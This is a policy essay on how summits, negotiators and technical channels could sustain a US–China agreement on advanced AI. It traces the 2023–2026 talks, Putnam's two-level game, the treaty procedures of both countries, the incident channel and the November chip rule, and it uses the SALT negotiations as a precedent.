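# How summits and technical experts could sustain a US–China agreement on advanced AI

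## How rival governments make and keep agreements

The United States and China lead the world in advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the agents built on them. Their governments have discussed its dangers on and off since 2023. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about the technology and on a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to the White House statement that Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the American government's new name for advanced AI; China keeps "AI".)

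Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. Trump told Xi that they were "never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* also reports a more cautious view from Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who thinks frequent meetings are useful only if they leave behind institutions that can settle most disputes without the two presidents. Trump has about two years left in office. What would keep an agreement on advanced AI working once the leaders who made it have left or stopped getting along?

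How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what the two sides promise. They might agree to warn each other of incidents, exchange methods for testing models, keep humans in control of weapons, or limit the development of the most capable systems. Warnings and exchanges of methods need little trust, because each side sees what it receives. Human control of weapons is much harder to check from outside, and limits on development would probably need inspectors or sensors in data centres. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to take up testing, human judgement and the incident channel. He did not list limits, and Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he would not allow anything that could control or restrain SI (Interfax-Ukraine,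 *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

### Who negotiates, and what they can decide

Leaders, senior negotiators and technical experts each do a different part of the work. Only leaders can decide that there should be an agreement, overrule a reluctant ministry, or make progress on one subject depend on concessions in another, which diplomats call linkage. But leaders have little time. The Shenzhen meeting took about an hour, which AI had to share with Iran, the Strait of Hormuz and farm exports. In that time, leaders can approve a text but can hardly write one, so officials prepare "deliverables", results ready for the leaders to announce.

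Senior negotiators, who are ministers, ambassadors or special envoys, draft the text and trade one clause against another within their instructions. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990) requires the State Council, China's cabinet, to examine the Chinese draft of any major agreement before signature. If negotiations lead to major changes, the revised draft must go back to the State Council. A Chinese envoy who seems slow to accept a new idea may not have the authority to accept it that day.

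Technical experts have the least formal power and cannot commit their governments to anything new, but they settle what a commitment means in practice. They decide which failures of an AI system count as incidents, how serious an incident must be before one government has to tell the other (the notification threshold), what the message should contain, and who answers it at night. Until someone settles these points, the promise is hard to keep or to break. The incident channel was in roughly this state in November 2026. The Straits Times reported that the two governments had agreed in principle to explore it, but its scope and operation remained unclear.

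Handing work from leaders to officials can take months, even in trade, where both governments have long had specialists and procedures. Trump and Xi's summit in May 2026 led to a Board of Trade, whose officials first met about six months later, by video, on 13 November. Its working group on agriculture had still not met.

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. Only Track 1 can produce a commitment. In Track 2, a retired general or a university scientist can try out an idea that is too risky for an official to raise yet, and in Track 1.5 officials can listen to it without endorsing it. The unofficial tracks probably matter more for AI than they did for missiles, because many of the people who best understand the newest models work for companies. A technical channel, as the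 term is used here, is more formal than the unofficial tracks. It is a regular line of contact between specialists whom the two governments employ or authorise, with a mandate to settle technical questions.

### From a spoken understanding to a treaty

The lightest form of agreement is an understanding that leaders reach in conversation. On 20 November, for example, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Beijing, in its own summary of the meeting, called more generally for keeping AI under human control. When leaders leave no common text, each government can give its own account of what they said.

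A joint statement records the wording that both governments have agreed on. It is normally a political commitment that does not bind in international law, so a government that breaks it loses only credibility with the other side. A treaty is binding but needs a two-thirds vote of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. The president can conclude an executive agreement, which is also binding, without that vote.

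The president needs legal authority to make an executive agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reports the State Department's position that this authority can come from an earlier treaty, a statute, or the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution. Courts have said little about how far those Article II powers extend. Congress can also limit the use of executive agreements, and in the past it has barred presidents from joining certain types of agreement without the Senate's approval or a statute. The State Department has relied on Article II alone for political commitments, even major ones such as the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026.

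Congress does have a right to know. Under the Case-Zablocki Act, which it widened in 2022, the Secretary of State must send it every month the texts of new executive agreements. The same duty now covers non-binding instruments if they could have a significant impact on foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about them in writing. No vote has to follow. The Congressional Research Service points to two gaps that bear on AI:

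- The Act requires the government to put oral agreements into writing if they are binding, but has no equally explicit rule for oral understandings that are not.
- It exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

An understanding like the one Bessent described could therefore go unreported, depending on which department handles it, although the State Department has reported a multilateral political understanding on the military use of AI. Reporting has been patchy, and in June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, told the department to make its reports more timely and complete.

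In China, an agreement's subject, more than its American label, determines who must approve it. China's 1990 law on concluding treaties reserves some subjects for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the permanent core of the legislature. These include treaties of peace and friendship, borders, extradition, anything inconsistent with existing Chinese law, and anything the two parties agree to make subject to ratification. Other agreements need only the State Council's approval, and minor ones are sent to it for the record. A ministry can decide by itself on an agreement in its own name if the matter is within its powers and not of major importance. An exchange of testing methods between a Chinese ministry and an American department might therefore need only registration with the Foreign Ministry, while a limit on development that contradicted Chinese law would have to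 go to the Standing Committee. If the two countries' procedures differ, the agreement takes effect only after both have completed them and notified each other.

The Communist Party ranks above these bodies. Under rules in force since January 2023, officials must report treaties that involve vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them (Xinhua, *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties*, 2022). Another statute assigns foreign policy-making and the supervision of its implementation to a "central leading body for foreign affairs" (China Daily, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). A significant AI agreement would almost certainly pass through that body, which belongs to the Party rather than the ministries.

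In China, the approval that is hard to get thus tends to come before the negotiator signs, and the legislature is unlikely to surprise him afterwards. In the United States, it tends to come later. A president can sign a treaty and then find that the Senate will not vote for it, or that Congress will not pass the law he needs to carry it out.

### The two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) gave a general account of this problem by picturing a negotiator at two tables. The negotiator faces foreign counterparts at the first and, at home, legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own advisers at the second. A move that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other, but the negotiator must bring the same agreement to both.

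Putnam called the bargaining between negotiators Level I and the decision at home Level II. He used "ratification" for any formal or informal Level II process that an agreement must pass before a country endorses it or carries it out. A country's "win-set" is the set of all possible Level I agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. Amendments are not allowed because a change on one side reopens the bargaining with the other. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

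A large win-set, the range of deals a negotiator could get approved at home, makes agreement more likely. But it also weakens his position, since the other side knows he could get a worse deal approved. A small win-set lets him argue that he can't concede more. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy sixty-seven senators. But if the win-set is smaller than the negotiator thought, he may make a promise that he intends to keep but can't get approved at home. Putnam called this involuntary defection, as distinct from voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it benefits from cheating.

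None of this requires a democracy. Putnam's examples include the Japanese military, which had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In China, the domestic negotiation would involve Party bodies, ministries, the security services and the armed forces. Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether these groups would support an agreement than to count likely votes in the US Senate.

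In a hypothetical case, two leaders want each government to warn the other of a serious AI incident and have only the deadline left to settle. Both would be happy with 24 hours. To meet that deadline, Washington needs American companies to report their failures almost immediately, which requires an act of Congress. The companies fear that a rival will receive a list of their weaknesses, and their allies in Congress will accept no deadline shorter than 72 hours. In Beijing, the security ministries will accept 24 to 48 hours, because a shorter deadline leaves no time to investigate and a longer one makes the warning useless. The leaders sign at 24 hours, which is inside the Chinese win-set (the range of terms that can win approval at home) but outside the American one, and the reporting bill dies in committee. A year later, an American model does serious damage abroad. The White House learns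 of it on the third day and Beijing on the fourth, and Chinese officials cannot tell whether the president broke the agreement deliberately or never had the power to keep it.

No single deadline could have saved that deal, because one side would accept nothing shorter than 72 hours and the other nothing longer than 48. Splitting the duty into two reports might have saved it. Specialists from both sides could design an alert due within 24 hours, based only on what the government itself already knew, and a technical account due some days later. Congress might accept the alert because it exposes no company's secrets, and the Chinese ministries might accept a later account because they would already have the alert. Leaders rarely have the time or the knowledge to find such a split.

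Something close to the home-table problem arose in practice that November. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Trump administration announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' access to American AI chips through data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* traces the restrictions to divisions inside the administration. It notes that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped to draft them, sat beside Trump as he called Xi a friend. The restrictions broke no AI agreement, and they may have been deliberate pressure rather than a loss of control, but Beijing had to guess which.

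Putnam's leading example is more hopeful. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra spending worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. The Germans and Japanese acted more than six months before Carter did, and the agreement had no clause to protect them if he broke his promise. Carter nevertheless decided in April 1979 to lift the price controls gradually, though his domestic advisers won a delay that put completion in 1981, after the presidential election. Putnam argues that the bargain worked because a powerful minority in each government already wanted, for domestic reasons, what the foreigners were demanding, and the summit gave that minority enough influence to prevail.

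Bonn is an easy test for the two-level game, however, because the participants were allies and anyone could look up the price of oil. A rival would find it much harder to observe whether a laboratory has concealed an incident or whether a human has really reviewed a targeting decision. The two-level game explains well whether a leader can deliver on an agreement, but it is less useful for explaining how the other side would know whether the leader had done so.

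### Five questions for earlier agreements

Washington has made agreements with Moscow or Beijing on nuclear arms, incidents at sea, hacking, science and climate. Some lasted decades and others faded within a few years. Scholars disagree about why arms agreements last, but five questions make it possible to compare these cases with each other and with a possible AI agreement.

1. Who committed? A promise by one president, a binding agreement between governments and an arrangement between two navies expose different people if it fails, and need different approvals at home.
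2. What came before and after? An agreement may stand alone or belong to a series. Putnam, drawing on work by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, noted that players who expect to meet again are much less tempted to cheat.
3. Which experts met, and how often? It matters whether they had a mandate and a schedule, or came together only when a summit was near.
4. How did each side check compliance? Inspections, sensors, exchanges of data and intelligence all count as verification, and some agreements had almost none.
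5. How did it end, if it has ended? An agreement can expire on its date, one side can withdraw, or the meetings can stop while the text remains formally in force.

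## The US–China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have twice tried to start regular talks about AI. The first attempt began under President Joe Biden in November 2023. It led to one meeting of officials and, in November 2024, a short statement about nuclear weapons and military AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping began the second attempt in 2026 and put the officials who handle tariffs in charge of it.

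### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Relations had been poor for more than a year. Beijing had cut off most military contacts, and an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon. The two presidents agreed to restore the military contacts, to work together against the fentanyl trade, and to hold government talks on the risks of advanced AI. The White House announced the AI talks in a single sentence, without a date or an agenda, and officials took six months to arrange the first session.

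American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, though several technical ministries also sent officials. The United States chose technology specialists to lead its delegation and China chose a specialist in relations with America, which suggests that the two governments expected different kinds of discussion.

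The Americans wanted to compare views on the risks of AI. They had told reporters that they would not negotiate over export controls, the rules that keep the best American chips out of China. The Chinese objected to those controls in the meeting anyway, and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI. Each government then published its own summary, and neither announced a date for a second session.

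Biden and Xi returned to the subject in Lima on 16 November 2024, at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. The White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence in developing AI for military use. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, Beijing repeated this in its own summary, and the officials in Geneva had probably not discussed nuclear decisions. The Geneva session therefore seems to have contributed little to the Lima statement.

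The Lima statement was still unusual, because Beijing had long resisted talking about its nuclear arsenal in any form. The two governments had briefly revived their nuclear arms talks a year earlier, but those had stalled, and a senior American official had complained in public about China's lack of response. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, called the statement "the first kind of nuclear agreement" between the two countries, though Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin had pledged in 1998 not to aim nuclear missiles at each other's country.

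The statement required little of either side. Neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and the presidents offered no way to check that a human was in control. They also did not define control. For example, software might read the radar data, report an attack and recommend a launch, leaving an officer five minutes to agree. The officer would make the decision, but would base it on information that only a machine had examined. Specialists could have worked on that problem, but the presidents did not assign anyone to it.

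The two governments held no second session on AI before Biden left office in January 2025. The election is one likely reason, since Trump had won it eleven days before the Lima meeting and Beijing had little to gain from a session with officials who were about to leave. Xi used the Lima meeting partly to address the next president. Philippe Le Corre of the Asia Society, also quoted by CNA, thought Xi was suggesting that Washington stop or at least limit its export controls. Those controls are another likely reason, because Beijing wanted to discuss them more than any other AI issue and the Americans had ruled that out before the Geneva session. It is hard to tell which reason mattered more.

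### AI joins the trade agenda

Trump's second term began with a tariff war. In the autumn of 2025, negotiators in Kuala Lumpur worked out a truce under which both countries suspended some of their tariffs and export restrictions. At a meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi built on the truce by founding a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. By September the Board of Trade had its first task, lowering tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Board of Investment deals with issues such as market access for American companies and more predictable treatment for Chinese ones.

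The quarrels continued after the truce. In late July, as Bessent prepared for Xi's visit to Washington, an unnamed source told Axios that the United States had complained repeatedly through the trade and economic channel about Chinese measures against American firms (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). The source said that China had "continued to escalate" and that there would be consequences.

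AI entered the same channel two months later, on 20 September, when Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for the eighth round of trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one short sentence at the end of a report on trade. Four days later, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention Geneva, where the two foreign ministries had been involved. Berkowitz reported that Bessent used the New York meetings mainly to press for the incident channel.

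Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before it began, Trump lowered expectations, writing that AI would be a big topic "but I want to leave it exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. At the White House, Xi spoke of a shared capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

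### Two versions of the September agreement

The governments published separate texts rather than a joint one. The White House issued a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. On AI, the two documents are so similar that officials must have worked from common wording, but they differ in places.

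| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
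| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" throughout |

The disagreement over the name is mostly a matter of Trump's taste. He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. But the name could matter later if lawyers had to decide which systems an agreement covers. "Super intelligence" might suggest only the most powerful models, while "AI" includes almost any software that learns from data.

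The American and Chinese wordings of the date differ by one preposition, and an exchange in October would have satisfied only the American one. Both governments called the exchange they were planning the "next" one, so they evidently counted the New York conversation as the first.

Beijing's list also suggests that AI was a lower priority than trade. On trade, the two presidents endorsed the work of two named teams and gave "instructions that they be implemented". The AI item, seventh of eight, contains no such instruction and names no team. The list ends with a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If a military AI system malfunctioned, two channels might therefore apply, but neither exists yet.

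Both governments left most of the working details open. They did not specify:

- who leads the dialogue on each side, and which ministries or companies take part;
- how often it meets after November;
- what counts as an incident, and how serious one must be before a government has to report it;
- how quickly the warning must come, and whether the other side may ask questions;
- what the receiving government may do with the information.

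The meaning of "incident" is probably the hardest of these to settle. Bessent has said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, which he calls dangerous. Suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to shut down an American hospital. An American official might expect a call from Beijing, because the model is Chinese. A Chinese official might reply that the model worked as designed, that the developer did not know who was using it, and that this was a crime for the police. Both readings of the September wording would be reasonable. Specialists in AI security and criminal law need to settle such cases in advance, but few of them attend tariff negotiations.

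### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The only commitment in the September texts had been to exchange views. Bessent said he now expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. This is a more definite task, and testers can do useful work on it without revealing how a model was built, for example by comparing how they find out whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. The methods can still be sensitive, because anyone who has a good test for a dangerous ability can learn from it where to look for that ability.

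Six weeks after the presidents had agreed to the incident channel, Bessent still listed it among the things he expected, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the speech as the Treasury released it. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent afterwards reported an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, it was not in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version of what Xi said, which does not mention military decisions.

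Bessent gave three versions of the commitment in one interview, and they differ in scope. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". US and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile without a sailor's order. If future versions of these guns choose targets with AI, they would break the first and broadest version every time they fired on their own. The last and narrowest version would allow this, and would also allow a swarm of drones to select its own targets for days after an officer had ordered the attack.

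Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the narrow reading. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Liao supports the presidents' understanding but argues that without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement in military uses of AI. Either might have given American negotiators a definition to offer, but neither has passed.

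The Shenzhen meeting covered more AI issues than the Lima meeting, but its results on AI were not put in writing. In Lima, the presidents promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons and urged prudence on other military AI, but each government put its account in writing. Lack of time or opportunity does not fully explain the omission in Shenzhen, because Trump and Xi issued a written declaration that day with President Vladimir Putin of Russia. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

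Trump's remarks make the American position harder to determine. In Shenzhen he rejected anything that would control or stifle the technology. A day later he announced at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He may object only to rules made by international bodies, which would make these views consistent. But a Chinese official preparing the next session would not know which guardrails he meant.

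Whether the exchange promised for November took place depends partly on what the two governments meant by "exchange". In September The Korea Times took it to mean the presidents' own meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit. If so, it took place on 19 November, as one subject in a conversation of about an hour. The Straits Times reported before the trip that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which is consistent with that interpretation but could also describe a separate session between officials. The accounts of Shenzhen by AsiaOne and VOA mention no such session and no specialists taking part in one. Officials may still have met, since Xinhua also gave the September exchange in New York only a single sentence. The AsiaOne and VOA accounts do not mention the incident channel either, and neither government's public statements about Shenzhen, as these outlets report them, give any sign that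 it was open.

### What the trade channel does to the AI talks

Giving AI to finance and trade officials has some advantages, though it was not an obvious choice. The trade consultations had reached their eighth round by September, whereas the Geneva group met once. The leaders of the trade consultations are also more powerful. He Lifeng is a vice-premier and Bessent a cabinet secretary who travels with the president, so either can take a difficult question to the top of his government within a day. A senior director or a department head would have to send it up through several offices, where some officials might prefer to leave it unanswered.

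These officials also have a strong reason to keep meeting, because billions of dollars of trade depend on the truce and companies in both countries press for its renewal. No comparable group depends on an AI dialogue. The two governments attached the dialogue to the trade talks, which gave it regular meetings that it could not yet have sustained alone.

The drawback is that AI competes for attention with everything else in the talks. In a video call with He in early November, Greer urged Beijing to honour its promises on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals, and the Chinese side complained about American trade restrictions. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) describes this call without mentioning AI. Ministers with limited time together usually discuss the issues with the nearest deadlines, such as tariffs.

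The larger risk is that trade negotiators will tie cooperation on AI to trade concessions. If China wants permission to buy better chips, its negotiators may offer an exchange of testing methods in return, or withhold one until they get the chips. American negotiators may be tempted to do the same to sell soybeans. Such bargaining is reasonable for most goods, but it could close the channel for warnings about dangerous AI systems whenever tariff talks break down. Those warnings matter most when relations are bad, because each side is then quickest to assume that a strange cyberattack is deliberate.

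Finance and trade ministries also do not test AI models, so they would have to borrow specialists from other departments. The two governments have yet to say which departments. Until they do, the dialogue is run by two busy politicians and their staffs, and it may not continue after they leave.

### The November chip rule

The first test of linkage came within days of Bessent's speech. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could still rent time on the same chips in data centres abroad, for example in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export. On 16 November it released a rule to close the gap.

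Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, and is far too little to train a leading system. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, if the owner later rents them to Chinese customers above the limit. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements because American officials think that chips sent there are more likely to be diverted to unauthorised users.

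BIS released the rule at an awkward time, on the day Trump left for Asia, and scheduled its publication for 19 November, the day he was to meet Xi. Some press reports said the rule took effect immediately, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that it would bind companies only once published, which had not happened by 18 November. The firm also points out that the announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is odd because Commerce normally writes such rules itself. Bessent, whose department had helped draft the rule, was leading the talks with China on AI safety at the same time.

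Beijing did not cancel the summit, and by Bessent's account Xi still agreed to the understanding on military AI. This is some evidence, though not strong, that AI talks can survive a move against Chinese AI companies. Xi had other reasons to go ahead, since he was hosting the whole Asia-Pacific summit and wanted an extension of the truce. An unwritten understanding about human control also committed him to little, so he would not have needed to withhold it in protest. A better test would be whether China sends its specialists to a working session some months after the rule starts to affect those companies.

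Linkage may also have worked in the other direction. Critics had faulted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "I understand both sides of it", Trump said. If he was right about Lutnick's motives, the wish for good relations delayed an American security measure, although the administration eventually went beyond Megaspeed and restricted remote access in general.

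### Confidence-building or delay

People who have followed these talks can reasonably come to opposite conclusions about what the year achieved.

The favourable view begins with how little either president was willing to accept. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Bessent says the United States must stay ahead, so nobody was going to negotiate limits on development. Officials could hope for little more than warnings and testing methods, which are useful in themselves and also give people in each government a reason to find out who does what in the other. The Geneva session had no follow-up, but in 2026 AI was on the agenda in September and again in November. Arms control between Washington and Moscow also began with small steps, some of which took years.

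The sceptical view is that Beijing gained time from the talks and gave Washington only promises in return. The September agreement requires no reporting until the two sides define an incident, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting could delay agreeing on a definition. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories continue to improve, and American officials hesitate to impose controls that might spoil the next summit. Frequent summits make this worse, because another is always a few weeks away. Trump's comment about Lutnick is the best evidence for the sceptical view.

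The chip rule is evidence against the sceptics' view, since the administration issued it at the most sensitive moment of the autumn. It is also unclear that delay helps only China. The United States says it leads in AI, and a leader that opposes limits on itself has its own reasons to keep a dialogue vague. But the favourable view also lacks support so far. To build confidence, each side has to see the other keep a promise, and neither government has yet claimed to have sent a warning or shared a test. On the evidence of one autumn, neither side has had to give up much for the talks, which would explain why both were willing to hold them.

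Chinese officials, by contrast, describe the AI dialogue as one part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which rests on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and is guided personally by the two heads of state. At the dinner where Bessent spoke in November, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also called for reciprocity and said that the two countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation". Chinese negotiators have continued to object to American trade restrictions. From this point of view, it makes little sense to discuss the shared dangers of AI with a government that is trying to keep China from building it. Beijing made much the same complaint in Geneva in 2024. Bessent answers that safety and competition are separate, and that an agreement to keep humans in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". Americans find it easier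 to separate the two because the United States is ahead in AI and imposes the export controls.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The trade truce expires in January, and AsiaOne reports that its renewal and the final tariff cuts under the Board of Trade appear to have been left for that meeting. Those two items could easily take up the whole meeting. It is less clear what the presidents will do about AI there, and neither government's September text set a date for any exchange after November.

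## SALT: the first strategic arms agreements, 1969 to 1979

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. The talks began in Helsinki on 17 November 1969. On 26 May 1972, at a summit in Moscow, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I, which consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. An AI laboratory today could replace its best model several times in the two and a half years these negotiations took. A second round produced SALT II in 1979, which the US Senate never approved.

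### What the agreements limited

An anti-ballistic missile is an interceptor meant to destroy an incoming warhead. In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend their whole territory with these interceptors. The treaty allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972). If one country can shoot down incoming missiles, the other has a reason to build more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) argues that by limiting this pressure, the treaty helped make later cuts in both arsenals possible.

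The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines, but it did not limit warheads. The United States was already fitting several warheads to each missile, a technique known as MIRV, and the agreement allowed both countries to do so.

Satellites could count launchers, which was an advantage because neither country admitted inspectors. The ABM Treaty relied instead on "national technical means", the satellites and other equipment that each side operated itself. Both sides promised not to interfere with this equipment or deliberately hide things from it.

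### The delegation and the back channel

Gerard Smith, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov led the Soviet one. The delegations met alternately in Helsinki and Vienna for several months at a time. Smith had a good deal of expert help from Washington. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's volume of SALT documents counts nearly fifty meetings of the Verification Panel, a White House committee that first studied whether the United States could monitor an agreement and later reviewed all the technical questions. The delegation received seventeen sets of presidential instructions.

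By December 1970 the talks were stuck. Moscow proposed a treaty on ABMs alone, leaving offensive weapons for later. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to limit both together, because the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly and the American ABM programme was their best bargaining chip.

*Nixon and Arms Control*, an essay by Garrity and Mahan based on Nixon's secret tape recordings, describes how the White House bypassed the delegations. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and told the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union stopped starting work on new land-based missiles while the two sides negotiated limits on offensive weapons. Dobrynin took the offer to the Politburo, the Soviet Party's ruling committee, which accepted the main points by late April. On 20 May the two governments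 announced that they would conclude the agreements on ABMs and offensive weapons together.

The back channel settled in about four months a question that had held up the delegations for over a year. But Nixon and Kissinger kept the talks secret from Secretary of State William Rogers, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and Smith, who learned of them only on 19 May, the day before the announcement. Nixon and Kissinger feared leaks and resistance from officials, and Nixon also wanted the credit for himself.

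The secrecy caused trouble within days. Kissinger had tried to get the word "simultaneously" into the Soviet letter that recorded the deal, but had settled for Dobrynin's assurances. The Soviet delegation in Vienna then argued that the two sides should finish the ABM agreement before turning to offensive weapons, and Kissinger had to go back to Dobrynin to defend the bargain.

### The submarine missiles

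Kissinger also left a gap in the bargain by choosing not to stress submarine missiles in the talks that led to the May announcement, according to the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985). The State Department historians who wrote the study from official records could not establish why he made that choice.

Kissinger returned to the subject with Dobrynin early in 1972. The United States had 41 missile submarines and no plans to add more before the late 1970s, while the Soviet Union was building them steadily. In March Kissinger suggested that the Soviet Union might have more submarines than the United States if it scrapped old land-based missiles. Dobrynin was suspicious of such a generous offer and asked what the "angle" was. Kissinger replied that there was none, and that the Soviet navy could keep fewer of its submarines at sea at any one time than the US navy could.

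Kissinger shared some of this with Smith. In a message the State Department later published, *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he sent Smith Dobrynin's ideas about submarines "strictly for your own information" and added that nobody else had seen them. Smith could respond but could hardly ask his delegation to work on the ideas.

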